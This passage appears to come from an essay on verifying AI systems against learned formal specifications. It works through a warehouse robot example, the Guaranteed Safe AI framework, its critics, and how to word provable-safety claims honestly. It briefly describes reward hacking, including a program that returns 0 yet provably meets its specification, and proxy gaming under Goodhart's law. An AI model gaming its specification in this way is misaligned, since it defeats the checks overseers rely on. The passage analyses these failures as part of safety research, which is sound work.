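Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020), in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, combine planning with questions. If no teacher is available, the robot minimises regret. If one is, it performs the run about which it is least certain, ideally one that it considers acceptable with a probability of 0.5, and the teacher accepts or rejects it. Suppose the robot knows that it must place the bowl, and gives a probability of 0.3 to the rule that the plate must come first. The cautious plan puts the plate down first every time. To find out whether this is necessary, the robot places the bowl without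 the plate and waits for the verdict. (With the warehouse robot, engineers should obviously ask about fast driving near people in a simulator.)

In simulated tasks, a learner given only demonstrations was about as certain as one that also asked questions, but its beliefs were further from the true formula. The researchers suggest that several identical demonstrations may make the learner confident in a formula with too many restrictions. Questions help because the learner can try something that no demonstrator did.

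The researchers also had 27 people teach a robot to set a table, with two demonstrations and three questions each. Afterwards, the robot set the table correctly in every test run. But it rated the true formula most likely for only 14 of the 21 participants who taught a fixed arrangement, and for two of the six who taught a task with some optional objects. Correct test runs are therefore weak evidence that the robot has learned the right formula. The learning method also assumed that the teachers' verdicts were always correct.

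### When the intended formula is missing

Neither querying the designers nor planning with the candidate formulas can guarantee the intended behaviour if the intended formula is not among the candidates. Suppose the designers also want the robot to stop if somebody has fallen over, but no proposition records falls. Every candidate then allows the robot to keep moving slowly towards a person on the floor. Queries made only where candidates disagree will never cover this case, and a plan that satisfies every candidate may still have the robot run the person over.

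The probabilities in the planning example add up to 1 only because one of the three formulas is assumed to be right. If there is a 0.8 chance that the intended formula is in the set, and a plan satisfies candidates with a combined probability of 0.9, then the candidate set supports only a 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 probability that the plan satisfies the intent. The true figure could be as high as 0.92 if the plan also happened to satisfy any formula outside the set that might be the intended one, as the table-setting robot nearly did with δ = 0.3. But the candidate set gives no reason to expect this.

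The same limit applies to asking the designer questions. Before the first question, the chance of ending with the intended formula is already at most 0.8, even if every answer is correct. If there is a 0.86 probability that the designer's majority answers to 20 questions are all correct, the chance falls to about 0.69.

The 0.8 is hard to estimate because the recordings show which candidates fit, but not which formulas or propositions are missing from the language. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with GPT-oss, the candidates included a correct one in 88 per cent of tasks. The researchers could calculate this only because they had a reference answer for each task, which the warehouse designers don't have.

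One advantage of asking is that if the answers eliminate every candidate, the engineers know that the intended formula was missing or that an answer was wrong. They can then widen the formula language or check the answers. A planner that simply rescales the probabilities of the remaining formulas to add up to 1 gives no such warning.

Starting with a wider formula language makes the set of candidate formulas more likely to include the intended one. If designers can answer questions and each answer halves the set, a set twice as large needs only one more answer. Without those answers, a planner has to satisfy the additional formulas or give some of them up, so a larger set may make the robot slower and more restricted while leaving it unclear which restrictions the designers wanted.

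## What may a claim of provable safety say when the specification was learned?

Designers who have a proof usually want to tell customers and regulators, who may act on the claim. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a standard for such claims, called Guaranteed Safe AI. One reason they think advanced AI may be dangerous is that people find it hard to formalise a goal without leaving a substantial gap between what they specified and what they meant.

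The framework has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier certifies that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The definition sets a condition for each:

- The specification encodes how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
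- The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or an upper bound on a probability.
- The world model covers every future effect that is relevant to the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of caution.

A wrong specification can also weaken the condition on the world model. G(bay → slow) mentions only the robot's location and speed, so what happens to people is irrelevant to it. Engineers could leave collisions out of the model and still meet the condition as written. If the designers had chosen G(person → slow), they would have had to model where people walk to meet the same condition.

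The definition does not exclude learned specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications, or a probability distribution over them, because a single adequate one is hard to formulate. These could come from a learning process. The table-setting robot used this approach when it planned for 25 formulas at once.

### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining a specification by how much safety each would give if it succeeded:

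| Level | Where the safety standard comes from |
|---|---|
| 0 | There is no specification |
| 1 | A pool of people judges the system by their intuitions and preferences |
| 2 | A black-box AI system interprets rules in ordinary language |
| 3 | People write formal rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise |
| 4 | The rule is in formal logic, but neural components link some human concepts to physical states |
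| 5 | AI synthesises the parts of the specification, and people audit all of them |
| 6 | People write formal rules for comprehensive properties that take substantial effort to express |
| 7 | The specification encodes everything people might want, in every context |

The ranking assumes success, so it can't show which of two actual specifications is better. For example, a correct Level 3 rule about speed protects people more than a Level 5 rule whose auditors overlooked the corridor.

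The formula G(person → slow), with a camera-based detector for "person", is at Level 4, as is the stop-sign rule that Xie and colleagues checked with a second network. The proof covers only the detector's output, so an audit of a Level 4 formula must also examine the detector's errors.

A formula that an algorithm inferred from demonstrations belongs at Level 5 only once people have audited it. If nobody has read G(bay → slow), it doesn't qualify, however good the learning algorithm is. Auditing the parts separately may not be enough either. An auditor who knows the recordings might accept both the mined assumption that people appear only in the bay and the guarantee that the robot is slow there, but miss what the specification permits when it requires the guarantee only if the assumption holds.

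The warehouse robot would often combine the two levels, with an algorithm inferring the formula and a neural network supplying its propositions. Its auditors then need to check both the formula and the network.

### Proxies for harm

Many safety concepts, such as "harm", are hard to formalise, but designers can often find a proxy that is easier to define and measure. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy may track people's judgements of harm well in normal situations but diverge from them once a system optimises for it. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described the problem in 1975. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate, especially for a system that plans or optimises well. In the warehouse recordings, "bay" is a perfect proxy for "person", but it stops being one when a trained robot starts using the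 corridors.

They also require specifications that a system can satisfy completely, to relieve the pressure to optimise. A robot that already satisfies G(bay → slow) can't satisfy it any further by trying harder, whereas an unbounded reward can always increase. But the separate reward for fast deliveries still creates pressure to optimise.

When Dalrymple and colleagues discuss learning specifications from data, they focus mostly on reward functions and name three serious difficulties. Most data sources don't identify the underlying reward uniquely, even with infinite data. Many algorithms are highly sensitive to their assumptions about where the data came from. People typically can't interpret the learned reward. A temporal logic formula reduces the third difficulty because people can at least read it, but the warehouse recordings show that the other two remain.

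Designers who can't settle on the right formula may be able to choose a conservative one, which is sufficient for safety but not necessary. The simplest in the warehouse is G slow. If the robot is always slow, it is slow near people, so G slow has no false accepts relative to G(person → slow). It also requires no detector or map. But a 90-metre delivery takes three minutes at 0.5 metres per second, instead of one minute at 1.5. This approach works only because the designers already know that speed is what matters, which they could not learn from the recordings alone.

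Another suggestion, which Dalrymple and colleagues take from Seshia and co-workers, is to write the specification for the whole system. Engineers can formally specify that a vehicle must not hit anything, even though nobody can formally define correct object detection. The warehouse designers could likewise write their rule in terms of the true distance to the nearest person rather than the detector's output. The detector would then be part of the system being verified, and its error rate, which engineers can measure, would be part of the world model.

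### The case for real assurance

Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theoretical understanding later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. They add that developers in other safety-critical industries have to state every assumption behind their conclusion that a system is safe enough, and that the regulator can challenge any of them. They argue that explicit specifications would allow the same oversight of AI, including by the wider public.

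The appeal of the warehouse formula is that people can read it. If a robot hits somebody in the corridor, investigators can see that G(bay → slow) does not cover the corridor. If the robot had instead imitated the operator, they would have had to guess what the network had learned from the recordings. Somebody could also have noticed the omission before the accident, although reviewers in experiments were poor at finding what a formula wrongly allows.

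Another argument for formal verification is that it could save money. Developers have to repeat expensive tests for each new AI system, which tempts them to skip some. Once good specifications and scalable verification methods exist, checking each new system should cost much less. But reusing a learned formula also repeats its mistakes. G(bay → slow) would be a much worse rule in a second warehouse where people walk through every aisle, yet it would be just as easy to prove that a system satisfies it.

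Proofs can also help parties that don't trust each other, since each can check a certificate itself. Dalrymple and colleagues point to nuclear treaties, which depended to a significant extent on each side's ability to verify what the other was doing. A proof about a learned formula can help in the same way, provided both sides have agreed that the formula is the rule they want.

Some useful properties can be specified without a theory of harm. The paper's examples, which draw on work by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, include machines that nobody can log in to without the correct credentials, DNA synthesisers that can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted area.

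### The case that the problem has only moved

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing Python programs, criticised several such proposals in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He supports using formal verification alongside other methods, but thinks many papers claim too much for it. He says all formal methods face substantial difficulties from the gaps between the properties people want and the specification, between the specification and the implementation, and between the implementation and reality.

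In his best-known remark, he says that even with a world model, a specification and a verifier, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the model matches the world closely enough and that the verification is sound. He would prefer people to spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. He also argues that even small language models are far too large for verification tools, and that nobody knows enough biology to prove a DNA sequence safe for humans.

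These objections concern the world model and would apply even if the specification were perfect. The objection to learned formulas is separate, because a formula can be the wrong rule even when the world model is perfect. Better simulators won't correct a wrong rule, and critics who have shown that physics is hard to model have not thereby shown that specifications are hard to write.

A proof that a chatbot never spreads misinformation would need a specification of misinformation, which is hard to write. A genuine photograph of a flood can mislead people if somebody posts it as a picture of last night's storm. Whether the photograph counts as misinformation depends on what other people do with it, and two careful people may disagree about the answer in a way that more computing power won't settle.

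A DNA synthesiser can avoid having to work out what a sequence would do in a human body by rejecting any sequence that lacks a digital signature from an approved safety body. Engineers can try to prove that it never skips this check. This moves the hard judgement to the people who sign, but biosafety committees already make such judgements, and the proof would add assurance that the machine can't bypass them.

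The comparison with bridges is less comforting for an optimised system. Engineers also look for cheap designs, but they want the bridge to stand and would reject a design that met every written rule but was obviously going to fall. Training includes no such check, so rules that work for well-meaning engineers may fail for a learned policy.

In one of their examples, Dalrymple and colleagues propose replacing old software with a verified version. AI would infer the intended function from the old code and discuss the specification with the people concerned. If the old code contains a bug, the inferred specification may describe the bug, as some of the contracts that Wang and colleagues collected did. Only the discussion with people could prevent this.

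### What proponents have said since

Safeguarded AI, run by the British funding agency ARIA, has been the largest programme from this line of work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained why it was dropping its plan to fund specialised AI systems. General models had improved faster than he expected, so he wanted to build better tools for them, perhaps starting with a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure.

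He also argued that feedback from a trusted proof checker is much harder for an AI system to "reward hack" than feedback from tests, because the system has to prove its code correct for all cases. That requirement stops a program from passing by handling only the cases in the test set, but the program that returned 0 in Tan's Cowbell Packing problem provably met its specification for every input.

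The programme has since become more explicit about this. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that as verification scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people therefore need to understand and audit carefully. The programme funds work on tools that help people state their tacit goals and tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. It also asks whose preferences a specification reflects. For Ammann, success would mean specifications "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". This comes close to conceding that the problem has moved into the specifications and their assumptions, but it treats them as a better place to work on it.

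Other papers also distinguish checking a rule from checking a system. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) separates validating that the specified properties are desirable from verifying that a system has them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps this distinction and lists the search for specification loopholes under specification rather than verification. *The Missing Layer* (2026) argues that turning human intent into machine-checkable specifications is not yet a recognisable engineering discipline, and that without it, results from other areas of AI safety do not together provide usable oversight.

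Lahiri, writing about software, calls validating specifications the central bottleneck. He thinks the effort should depend on the stakes. For some programs, a few tests that settle the most likely misunderstandings are enough, while others need a full specification and a proof.

### Keeping a distance and doing no harm

How much a proof can establish depends heavily on the property. Suppose the warehouse designers want the robot to be able to stop before it reaches a person. The robot drives at 1.5 metres per second, reacts in half a second and, when loaded, brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared. It travels 0.75 metres before it starts braking and another 1.5² / (2 × 0.5) = 2.25 metres while braking, so it must start reacting when the person is at least 3 metres away.

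This rule can still be wrong. If the person is walking towards the robot at 1.4 metres per second, she covers another 4.9 metres in the 3.5 seconds the robot takes to stop, so the distance has to be nearly 8 metres. But any engineer can find this mistake by calculation and check the corrected distance with a tape measure and a dummy. Engineers can measure every term in the rule, so two who disagree about it can run the same test.

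Dalrymple and colleagues note that "do no harm" requires formal definitions of both harm and causation, and that "harm" is vague enough that people sometimes disagree about whether anybody was harmed. A robot that keeps its distance from everyone may still block a fire exit, drop a box on somebody's foot or delay a delivery of medicine, and someone has to decide which of these count as harm.

Designers also have to choose what to compare the outcome with. Ammann mentions specifications that limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing. A robot that drives past an injured worker without raising the alarm does no harm by that standard, because she would have been no better off if it had done nothing. Designers would disagree about whether this is acceptable, and the recordings don't show what these designers would think, because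 nobody was injured in them.

Learning widens the difference between the two properties. If an algorithm learns the braking distance from recordings, engineers can compare the learned number with the calculation. If it learns a classifier for "harm" from people's verdicts, they can check it only against more verdicts. Dalrymple and colleagues' examples include both kinds of specification. For self-driving cars, they propose a ranked set of separate rules, with a smaller core that must hold even outside the expected conditions. Their specification for household robots includes ensuring that no harm comes to humans, but they don't explain how to formalise this.

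### Does a remaining gap mean that nothing was gained?

A proof isn't worthless just because its formula may not match the designers' intent. Some critics conclude that it is, but they compare the proof with perfect safety instead of with what the designers would otherwise have had. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most approaches to AI safety need a formal specification, or at least a formal objective for the system to optimise. A robot trained on delivery times alone also has a gap between its objective and the designers' intent, and that gap is wider.

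Suppose that, without the formula, the robot would pass people too fast ten times a year in the bay and ten times a year in the corridors. If the model and the map are right, proving that the robot satisfies G(bay → slow) rules out the ten in the bay but not the ten in the corridors. The formula is wrong, but halving the number of dangerous passes is still a gain.

The gain can disappear if people rely on the proof for more than it covers. Suppose the managers hear that the robot is provably safe and remove the barriers that keep most people out of the corridors. If three times as many people now walk there, the robot passes somebody too fast 30 times a year, and the warehouse is more dangerous than it was before the proof. These numbers are invented, but the same thing can happen whenever people make decisions based on a false belief about what was proved. The proof also adds no safety if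 the formula is trivial or forbids only things the robot would never have done.

### Three claims about the delivery robot

Assume again that an algorithm has inferred G(bay → slow) from the 20 demonstrations and that a model checker has proved that the formula holds for every run of the model. The designers could announce this result in several ways.

"The robot is provably safe around people" is overstated, because it is a claim about the world and covers fire exits and falling boxes as well as speed. To prove it, the designers would need a specification that never accepts unsafe behavior, a detector that works in every situation and a model that leaves out nothing important. They have none of these, and more recordings wouldn't supply them.

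The claim *"The robot provably follows the safety rule that our operator demonstrated"* goes beyond the proof, though it sounds more careful because it mentions the rule's source. The proof is about G(bay → slow), and nobody has shown that this was the operator's rule. To support the claim, the designers would have to ask her about runs on which the remaining candidate rules disagree, such as a fast drive past a person in the corridor, and they may find that she followed no fixed rule.

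The designers can defend the following claim with the evidence they already have: "In our model of this warehouse, the robot never exceeds 0.5 metres per second while its map places it in the loading bay. An algorithm inferred this rule from 20 demonstrations in which people appeared only in the bay. The rule sets no speed limit elsewhere, and we have not shown that it protects people there." A customer who reads this knows she should keep people out of the corridors outside the bay or ask for a different rule.

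| Evidence about | Provably safe around people | Follows the demonstrated rule | The longer claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Examples of every way the robot could endanger somebody | Traces that rule out every rival formula | A description of the demonstrations, including what never happened in them |
| Validation | Grounds for believing that no policy could produce a false accept | The operator's verdicts on runs where the candidates disagree | An honest statement of what nobody has validated |
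| Labelling function | Correct labels everywhere | Labels that match what the operator was reacting to | A definition of "bay" as the area on the map, and the date of the last check |
| Operating conditions | All conditions, including those nobody has modelled | The conditions under which she drove | The loads, floors and speeds that the model covers |

The designers can justify a stronger claim. Suppose they ask about the corridor, adopt G(person → slow) and prove it for a retrained robot. Unless they have measured how often the detector misses people, they should claim only that the robot is slow "whenever the detector reports a person". Suppose people then judge 3,000 independent runs of the new policy against the intent and find none unacceptable. If those judgements are reliable, the designers can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.1 per cent of runs violate the intent.

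That figure doesn't depend on the proof or the formal specification. At 10,000 deliveries a year, it allows up to ten bad runs. If the model holds, the proof shows that none of these will involve driving fast past a detected person, which a sample of 3,000 runs could not establish. The designers should report the two results separately, because the figure gives weak assurance about the whole intent, while the proof gives strong assurance about only one clause of it.

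A claim should also state how long it applies. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof about n steps warrants confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A ten-minute delivery at ten steps per second has 6,000 steps, so the bound is 99.4 per cent if ε is one in a million, but 55 per cent if ε is one in ten thousand. They suggest that developers approve a system only for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless somebody verifies it again.

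They also recommend monitoring whether the world model's predictions hold while the system runs, and switching to a trustworthy backup controller when they don't. This detects a slippery floor or a heavier pallet. It won't detect a wrong formula, because the robot can pass a person in the corridor exactly as the model predicted. To cover that case, the designers could have the monitor also track the rival formulas and slow the robot whenever their verdicts differ. A person outside the bay would trigger the slowdown at once, provided a detector is running and the designers kept G(person → slow) among those formulas.

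As Ammann points out, anyone relying on the claim also needs good reason to believe that the proof applies to the system in question. The claim should therefore identify the versions of the policy, the map and the detector. After retraining, a computer can repeat the proof overnight, but people have to judge new runs.
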